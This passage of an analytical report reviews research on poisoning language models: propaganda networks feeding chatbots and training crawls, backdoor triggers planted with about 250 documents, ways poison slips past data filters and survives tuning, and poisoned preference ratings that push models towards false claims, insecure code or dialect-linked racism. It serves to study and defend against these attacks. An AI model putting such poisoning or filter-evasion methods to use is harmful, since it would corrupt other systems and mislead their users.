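Alyukov and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against grooming. They argue that if the Pravda network had succeeded in grooming chatbots, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions about the war. Instead, the sites appeared almost only in answers about obscure claims on which Pravda had little competition. The network also mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This suggests that it isn't looking for data voids,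 since an operator doing so would presumably concentrate on niche stories.

The finding about citations is solid for such a small study. The conclusion about grooming is weaker, for two reasons.

The "grooming" and "data void" explanations don't exclude each other. "Grooming" describes what the publisher wanted, while "data void" explains why the page got into the chatbot's answer. A publisher with thousands of articles a day doesn't need to target voids, because some of the articles will fill one anyway. An invented story also creates its own void, as the Apollo-9 wristband did. Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, also accepts the role of voids, and in *AI and Data Voids* describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. GDI goes further and says that adversaries can also create the gaps.

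Citations also explain few of the false answers. Only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim, so citations don't explain the other 17 of the 21 answers that supported one. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. Those answers may have come from training data, other websites or plain error. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have made the answers up, because several agreed with the same false claims and none invented web addresses, but they didn't test the alternatives. Their data-void account therefore fits the citations well but leaves most of the false answers unexplained.

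Better evidence of intent would have to come from the operators rather than from more audits of chatbots. It could include contracts, internal messages, or server settings that treat AI crawlers differently from human visitors.

Two experiments could test whether the network changes chatbots' answers. In the first, researchers would compare how often chatbots repeat each of two equally obscure falsehoods, one that the network had spread widely and one that it had not, using many such pairs. If the rates were the same, the network's flooding would have little effect. In the second, they would publish an accurate report on a neglected claim and leave the propaganda pages up. If chatbots then stopped repeating the claim, the main problem was a shortage of accurate sources.

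In a third test, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 suspect sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only 1 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI rightly says that 34 answers per condition are too few to show a difference. Reliably testing for a gap that small would take several hundred per condition. If a larger test gave the same result, it would mean that blocking known propaganda sites isn't enough, perhaps because other sites carry the same claims.

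These techniques aren't only Russian. When asked about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that NewsGuard describes as reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

### Propaganda in training data

Blocking a site from searches doesn't help once a model has trained on its text, so DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

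That is fast growth from almost nothing. A single monthly release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if one release included all 40,000, they would be only 1 page in 50,000. DFRLab expects them to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, where they make up a larger share of the available pages. The next section covers how few documents can change a model, but nobody has yet shown that these ones did.

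DFRLab couldn't test it, because the large open model that it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, learned from text only up to December 2023, and most Pravda articles are newer. It tested older material instead by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
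| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty shells, because the text loads only in a browser | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, distributed through the same PR channels | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

The successful cases are strong evidence that the model trained on this text, but not that a chatbot would assert it. A base model continues whatever it is given, so a model that had memorised the RT article could still describe the laboratory story as false when asked about it. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. DFRLab takes the missing Doppelgänger text as a sign that archived pages aren't always used in training, which is true, but the model may have trained on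 that text anyway.

In a much larger survey, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl made for training language models. They found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, including repeats across crawls (about 58 million without them). They counted any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including both the BBC and RT, and labeled each one as editorially independent or controlled.

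In English, state media makes up only 0.2 to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl. In some smaller languages it's a major source:

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | |
| Chinese | 0.2% | |

Roughly a tenth of the Uyghur text comes from controlled outlets. Norwegian has a similar overall share to Belarusian, but none of it is controlled. The figures for Russian and Chinese are low because the rest of the web in those languages is much bigger, not because those governments publish little.

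Two experiments tested whether state propaganda influences models, not just whether it is present. Waight and colleagues (2026), whose work Li and colleagues summarise, found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data, then trained models further on it. The models became more favourable towards the Chinese government. This shows that such text can shift a model's attitude, though extra training on selected material is a more concentrated exposure than the same articles scattered through billions of other pages.

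Li and colleagues tested how retrieved articles affect the answers of four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from the state media of the countries claiming it. When they gave a model articles from only one country's outlets, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so probably written for foreigners. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 combinations, rose in 2 and stayed about the same in 6. Retrieving Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in 7 of 8.

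Mixing the claimants' outlets made the answers more consistent across languages but less accurate by the Wikipedia standard. A live search tool would normally find other sources too, so the effect on real users is probably smaller, except in languages where one government's outlets dominate.

In the same dataset, controlled state media outlets grew only slightly as a share of English text, from about 0.14% in 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025. Their share of English state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, which is easy to mistake for a propaganda campaign, but state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages over that time. Part of the rise also depends on the labels, since the researchers applied 2025 ratings to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

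Li and colleagues attribute the sharp climb after mid-2024 mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed far less. When an independent broadcaster blocks AI crawlers to protect its work, state-controlled outlets make up a larger share of the news a model learns from, even if they publish nothing new.

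## How much poisoned training text does it take to change a model?

About 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest researchers have tested this way. There is no comparable number for changing a model's belief, meaning the answer it favours when asked an ordinary question. The amount needed probably depends on how much unpoisoned text covers the same subject, and later tuning can remove much of the effect.

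### How a repeated pattern becomes behaviour

During training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. A single document barely changes the model, but if the same continuation repeatedly follows the same kind of context, the small adjustments add up and the model begins to produce it.

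A rough count shows why a trigger should be easier to plant than a false belief. Suppose a context appears $n_p$ times in poisoned text, always followed by the attacker's words, and $n_c$ times in clean text, followed by something else. A model that simply matched these frequencies would produce the attacker's words with probability

$$p = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

An attacker can choose a trigger that nobody else writes, so that $n_c$ is zero and $p$ is 1 however much clean text the developer adds. For a false claim about medicine B and the liver, $n_c$ might be 10,000, and 250 false pages would give a $p$ of 250/10,250, or 2.4%. If the developer doubled the training text, $n_c$ would double, and the attacker would need twice as many pages to keep $p$ the same.

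By this reasoning, planting a trigger requires a fixed number of poisoned documents, while planting a claim that clean text contradicts requires a fixed share of the training text. The formula is only a first guess, because real models generalise across wordings instead of counting examples.

A changed belief also affects more people than a backdoor, because it can reach anyone who asks about the subject.

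### The fixed-share assumption

Early experiments assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) was poison. They wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant. Afterwards they tuned the models into chatbots, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers, and checked which of four attacks still worked:

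| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Output gibberish | Yes | Survived, affecting up to 100% of prompts |
| Reveal the text of the prompt | Yes | Survived; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

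The last attack is the closest to the false claim about medicine B. It covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The researchers trained on 40 questions for each comparison and tested on 10 others. They counted the attack as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite, which doesn't guarantee that the model would write the planted answer.

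If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models would be well protected. OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-5.5 reports more than 10 trillion training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length used in the next study.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller shares, but only for the gibberish attack. The attack clearly survived tuning at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but had no clear effect at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Since all their models trained on the same amount of text, they couldn't tell whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

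### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and, with repeats and variations, trained 72 models.

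Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. An example from Anthropic, which took part in the study, starts with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate. The researchers measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output, or how hard the text was to predict. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

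The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The poisoned documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training text. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, a share about 22 times as large, but the attack worked about equally well on both models.

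The earlier gibberish results fit this finding when measured in tokens. In the 2024 study, the attack worked with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the 2025 study, it worked with 420,000 but not with about 168,000.

Two other experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

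### What the 250-document result leaves open

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger, because clean text contains no examples of other behaviour in that context. The gibberish also deceives nobody, since readers can see that the answer is broken. The result therefore can't be applied directly to the roughly 40,000 Pravda articles in Common Crawl, which have no known trigger and make claims that other pages may contradict.

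Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. The researchers tested this on the language-switching trigger by training for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The attack's success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier. They didn't run this test on the gibberish trigger.

They also did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive realistic safety tuning. The 2024 results suggest that this depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers, since the gibberish attack survived and the jailbreak did not.

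260 billion tokens is about a fortieth of what OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5. The required number of documents barely changed over a twentyfold increase in clean text, so a sudden jump just beyond that range is unlikely. But the number could still rise slowly, and no published test covers models the size of GPT-5.5.

### Getting poison past the filters

An attacker has to plant more documents than the model needs to read, because developers discard most of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for comments on ordinary web pages. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters of an open dataset called Dolma 3:

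$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which an automated program could easily do.

This arithmetic makes the attack look somewhat too easy. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain only about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study. Some sites with comment sections would also block automated posts. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers didn't test this on them.

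Wikipedia may also be less useful to attackers than it once seemed. Zhang and colleagues calculated that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset they used. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, though its share of the tokens may differ.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands. Rewriting can therefore remove a crude backdoor but leave in a false claim written in normal prose.

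### Do beliefs also depend on the number of documents?

The same study planted brand preferences that needed no trigger, such as Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On held-out questions, clean models chose the attacker's brand 52 to 55% of the time. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, that figure rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

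The researchers report their results by share, but the number of poisoned tokens can be worked out because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The 709-million-parameter model read about 11 times as much text as the 65-million one, so a tenth of the share gave it nearly the same number of poisoned tokens:

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards attacker's brand |
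|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens far more closely than their share of the training data. This is surprising under the simple formula, because the larger model was also trained on more clean text about these companies. The clean text may have given the models no strong preference, leaving little for the poisoned text to counteract. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text. The result covers preferences between similar brands and may not hold for a claim that thousands of pages contradict.

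Tuning on clean example answers removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 0.1% poison, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When the poison had no conversation labels, and so looked more like normal web text, no shift remained in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (−0.3 points). With only 20 held-out questions per brand pair, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

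This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 study, in which planted beliefs survived two rounds of tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different tuning data and planted different sets of comparisons, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Predicting the effect on a commercial assistant would require knowing which result holds for larger models.

### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

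In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested false claims that clean text contradicts. They continued training eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. They trained matched models on true statements instead. In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time.

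The researchers then used the models' answers in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched models. The program can correct one wrong answer, which hides part of the damage, but the models also seem to have applied the false fact inconsistently when the question took a different form.

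The game also revealed damage that the direct test missed. With Gemma 2 9B, the program's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, though it picked the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often. In most of the extra errors, it picked another city, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead the program to an unrelated card. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in picks of the false capital, but Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, had the second largest.

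A more realistic experiment used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After models were trained on 100 such passages, which made up 1.76% of the additional text, 15 of their 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The same claim appeared in one answer from models trained on neutral text and three from models trained on corrected posts.

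Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183, so a search for the false figure would have missed the other 8. The false wording had more effect than the false number. When Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that gave the correct count of 24 but called the cases arrests for arson, 58.3% of answers repeated the arrest claim. No answers repeated it when the passages gave the count as 183 but used the correct legal wording.

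Retraining on true statements didn't always repair the damage. In one experiment, researchers trained a single small model on false statements about capitals in place of true ones, then retrained it on the true ones. The model then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct tests, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, as they usually would on the web, accuracy after retraining was 82.7%.

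All these experiments introduced the poisoned text late in training and in high concentration. They show how a model behaves after it has learned a falsehood, but not how many poisoned pages it would take to teach it one during initial training on trillions of tokens.

### A theory of gradual damage

In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, examined a different kind of harm: how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ grows. They trained small language models with and without random poison and compared their perplexity on clean text:

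$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage falls as the share of poisoned text shrinks. Standard smooth models of training predict $a = 2$, because a fully trained model's error is at a minimum, where a small change to its parameters raises the error in proportion to the square of the change. Cutting the share tenfold should then cut the damage a hundredfold. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

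At the stage of training where the researchers compared model sizes, larger models had higher values of both $C$ and $a$. A higher $C$ means more damage at a given share, but a higher $a$ makes the damage fall faster as the share gets smaller. The results therefore don't show that larger models are generally more or less vulnerable.

Halder and colleagues solved a simplified learning problem to explain the odd exponents. In it, rare examples carry much of the useful information and the learner caps extreme values. Clean data dilutes the poison when there is plenty of it for every quantity the learner has to estimate, but a single poisoned example can badly distort an estimate based on only a few clean ones. For one setting of the problem, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data, so cutting the poison a hundredfold cuts the damage a hundredfold. With scarce data the exponent is 0.5, and the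 same reduction in poison cuts the damage only tenfold.

This is a plausible reason to worry more about a rarely discussed medicine than a common one, but the theory doesn't test it. The theory covers average prediction quality, not triggers or beliefs, and its experiments used larger shares of poison than the attack studies. Applying it to real language models also requires assumptions that the researchers haven't established. It is consistent with the 250-document result, because a backdoor can work perfectly while leaving almost all other text unaffected.

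### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims in The Pile, a public training dataset that includes many biomedical papers. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team used AI to generate 150,000 articles in 24 hours. Clinicians judged the models' output without knowing which model had written it.

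The quoted result is a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which could mean 4.8 percentage points or a much smaller relative rise. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news article, over 7% of answers were harmful when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, and over 10% when 0.01% was. Poisoning clearly increases harmful answers, but the size of the increase at the lowest dose is unclear without the rate for an unpoisoned model.

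Poisoned text that makes up 0.001% of the training data can also be a much larger share of the text on a single subject. Kowatek gives an average of well over 200,000 mentions for each of the 60 medical topics in the study. If vaccines are near that average, 2,000 articles would be roughly 1% of the mentions. The names of specific medicines were among the rarest terms that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, so the same number of articles about medicine B would make up a larger share of its mentions.

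The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. They multiplied 2,000 articles by 20 because the training text was 20 times larger, which assumes that the attack needs a fixed share of the training text. If it needs a fixed number of articles instead, 2,000 might be enough. The cost estimate leaves out the expense of getting the articles into the training data.

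Standard tests didn't reveal the poisoning. The corrupted models matched clean ones on common medical benchmarks, so Alber and colleagues also built a tool to screen individual answers. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored within a few points of the clean versions on most benchmarks. In the experiments with false capitals, a model's score on a general test of 14,042 questions fell by 4.4 points, but training on true capitals lowered it by almost the same amount. The 0.3-point difference was well within the margin of error.

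Like ECE, a benchmark score averages over many subjects, so it can hide serious damage to one of them.

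## Can user ratings and preference labels teach a model falsehoods?

An attacker who writes preference data directly can use it to teach a model falsehoods, at least in small models. This is much harder for an ordinary user, who can only rate what the model says. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated such a user in *LLM Hypnosis*. The ratings changed which of two statements a model picked and led it to write insecure code, but they seldom made it state a new falsehood when answering an open question.

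### How one label moves an answer

Developers can tune a model on people's choices between two replies by first training a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. If the preferred reply scores $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, it predicts that people will prefer a reply that scores 2 over one that scores 1 in 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. A wrong label can teach the reward model an error, which it may then reward in thousands of new replies.

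Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. For a question $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

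Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before tuning. Each fraction measures how much tuning has raised or lowered the probability of one reply. The loss falls when the preferred reply's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given rise affects the loss.

Suppose a labeller prefers "B has no known liver risk" to "B causes liver failure", and $\beta$ is 1. Before tuning, both fractions are 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the first reply and halves that of the second, the loss drops to 0.22. It drops by the same amount if the first reply's probability stays the same and the second's falls to a quarter of what it was. DPO can therefore reduce the loss without making the preferred reply any more likely, as long as its probability rises relative to the other's.

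A single label usually changes a reply's probability only slightly, and the size of the change depends on the starting probability. If a training step raises the probability of one of two possible replies from 50% to 55%, a step that changes the odds by the same factor would raise a probability of 1% to only about 1.2%.

### What can an ordinary user do?

In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, the user chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes every reply, so the user can't upvote a falsehood the model never produces. An upvote also achieves little if the model would have given that reply anyway.

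The attacker gets around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one when it comes up. A simple estimate shows why even odds work best. If the false reply appears with probability $p$, the user gets to upvote it in a share $p$ of attempts, and the push from each upvote at the start of tuning is proportional to $1-p$. The average push per attempt is then proportional to

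$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. The same rule applies to downvoting the true reply.

Models comply with such requests. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5 7B in 47% and Zephyr 7B in 68%. The researchers never tuned GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure shows only that a large commercial model can produce both replies at similar rates.

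The tuning experiments mainly used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the results were checked on Qwen. Most of the experiments used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. In the standard training set of 2,000 examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

To find out how much preference tuning could teach at best, the researchers first wrote false replies straight into the training set, which no ordinary user could do. They then limited the attacker to prompts and ratings:

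| What the attacker controls | Target | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples, including the replies | Planted claims | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and ratings | An invented animal | 51–65% (5% before) | Little effect at normal doses |
| Prompts and ratings | False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Little effect at normal doses |
| Prompts and ratings | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
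| Prompts and ratings, with DPO | An invented animal | 11% | 5% |

With direct access, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, at 62.9% after tuning and 63.2% before.

The two columns show results from a multiple-choice test, in which the model had to pick either the false statement or the correct one, and an open test, in which it had to say what the thing was, as if a real user had asked. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

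The 93% result with direct access shows that preference tuning can teach a small model a new claim. The user-only attack seems to fail because behavior learned under a contrived prompt doesn't carry over well enough to a plain question. Adding the plain question to the end of the contrived prompt raised the multiple-choice rate for the animal from 51% to 65%, but that wasn't enough for the attack to work on open answers.

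Insecure code is the exception. In 60% of open coding tasks, the attack at the standard dose made the model switch off a check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new concept. If so, user ratings would be better at pushing an assistant towards one of two familiar medicines than at teaching it an invented side effect.

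The researchers describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but that description doesn't fit very well, since 11% is far below 51–65%. The DPO results do show some effect under a second training method, though a developer's choice of method may matter a lot.

Hillel and colleagues also simulated the update, assembling the logs of prompts, replies and ratings themselves and tuning small open models on them. A company might discard such prompts, limit how many ratings it takes from one account, or mix ratings with other training signals. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate the private safeguards of commercial systems.

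### Attackers who write the pairs

Contractors, dataset publishers and insiders have more power than users because they can supply the replies as well as the labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wants the assistant to praise or criticise a chosen subject without any trigger. The six subjects included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees.

The attacker adds pairs in which the preferred reply mentions the subject in the desired tone, and other pairs that teach the reward model to reject mentions in the opposite tone. The added pairs made up 1% of the preference pairs in one public dataset and 4.6% in another. The preferred poisoned replies were also added to the example answers for the first stage of tuning, where they made up 5.1% and 2.3%, respectively.

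On average, the poisoned reward models chose the attacker's reply over the one people had originally preferred in 80 to 95% of comparisons. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, the same as for clean reward models, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack.

The assistant then went through three rounds of "best-of-N" training. In each round, it wrote 32 replies to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the assistant on the picked replies. This amplified the bias because the reward model kept picking replies with the planted tone. The attack counted as successful if the desired mentions became more common and appeared for at least 10% of test prompts, which happened in 18 of 24 cases. For positive mentions, 10 of 12 cases reached 95% or more. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and five cases stayed at 3% or below.

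A rate of 95% is so high that it could expose the attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that the assistant sometimes mentioned the subject even when the question had nothing to do with it. People would soon notice if an assistant praised Pfizer in a reply about gardening, for example.

They also found that a poisoned reward model, like user ratings, can reward only what the assistant writes. An attacker who corrupts the reward model alone would therefore probably need an assistant that already mentions the subject in the right tone in more than about 5% of its replies. A clean reward model rarely picked the planted replies until they made up most of what the assistant wrote. The researchers therefore suggest taking the example answers and the reward model's training data from different sources, so that one corrupted dataset can't affect both stages.

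*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with DPO. In one attack, 3% of the preference data trained the model to mention a brand or political topic whenever the prompt ended with a common short question. Averaged over four such targets, this trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5 9B) to 82 percentage points (Qwen-1.5 14B). Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

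Larger models weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Results for a single model also varied widely by target. Llama 3.1 8B's mention rate rose 47 points for Donald Trump but less than 1 point for immigration.

A second attack poisoned 5% of another dataset to make the model's replies less helpful, truthful or honest when the trigger appeared. It swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the dataset, starting with pairs of similar overall quality, where a swap is hard to spot.

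Fu and colleagues describe the relation between the amount of poison and its effect as log-linear, meaning that the points fall roughly on a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Because the effect varies widely between models, the relation is a poor basis for predicting how any particular model will respond.

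More recent results with DPO are weaker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the same set-up and poisoned 10% of the pairs so that the topic of AI would trigger an unrequested negative opinion of it. The attack succeeded in 30% of cases on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The paper suggests this may be because DPO focuses on relative preference. A model can lower the loss by ranking the poisoned reply above the alternative without becoming likely to write it. The same mechanism might help explain why the user-only attack on Zephyr did better on multiple choice than on open questions.

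Longer training doesn't necessarily remove the effect of poisoned data. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text stayed effective through five passes over training data that was 8% poisoned. But every pass included the poisoned data, so the experiment didn't test whether later training on clean data would remove the effect.

### Reversing existing labels

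A dishonest labeller may be unable to write replies and only able to mark the worse of two as better. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies how such an attacker should choose which labels to reverse.

The DPO formula explains why each reversal has a predictable effect. In the medicine example, $\sigma$ was 0.8 after training, so the honest label pulls the model towards the true reply with strength $\beta \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.2\beta$, while a reversed label pulls it towards the false reply with strength $0.8\beta$. The reversal therefore changes the total pull by $0.2\beta + 0.8\beta = \beta$, and this change is the same whatever the value of $\sigma$.

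Yang and colleagues analyse a simple class of models in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, each reversed preference label therefore shifts the direction of training by a fixed vector. The attacker must find the smallest set of reversals whose vectors add up to the desired change. This problem is hard in general, so they developed two approximate methods. They also derived conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can work.

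In one test on 50 comparisons from a public dataset, both methods found exactly the seven label reversals that the researchers had used to construct the problem. Training on the altered labels produced a model close to the attacker's target and clearly different from the clean one. But the attacker in this analysis knows the whole dataset, seven reversals are 14% of the labels, and the researchers had made sure that a solution existed. They didn't test a full language model, where the effect of a reversal changes during training. The result shows that carefully chosen reversals can steer this kind of training, but not how many an attacker would need against a commercial assistant.

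### When the trigger is a way of writing

People who contribute example answers can also aim the harm at one group of users. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with replies that expressed racist stereotypes, then mixed these pairs into ordinary example answers. This poisons instruction data, which is used before preference tuning and involves no ratings or comparisons.

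When 200 of about 4,200 examples were poisoned, the toxicity score for prompts in the dialect rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 5.3 to 35.1 in one with 3 billion. For the same prompts in standard English, the score rose to 11.5 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. People who write in the dialect would trigger the behaviour just by asking a question as they normally would.

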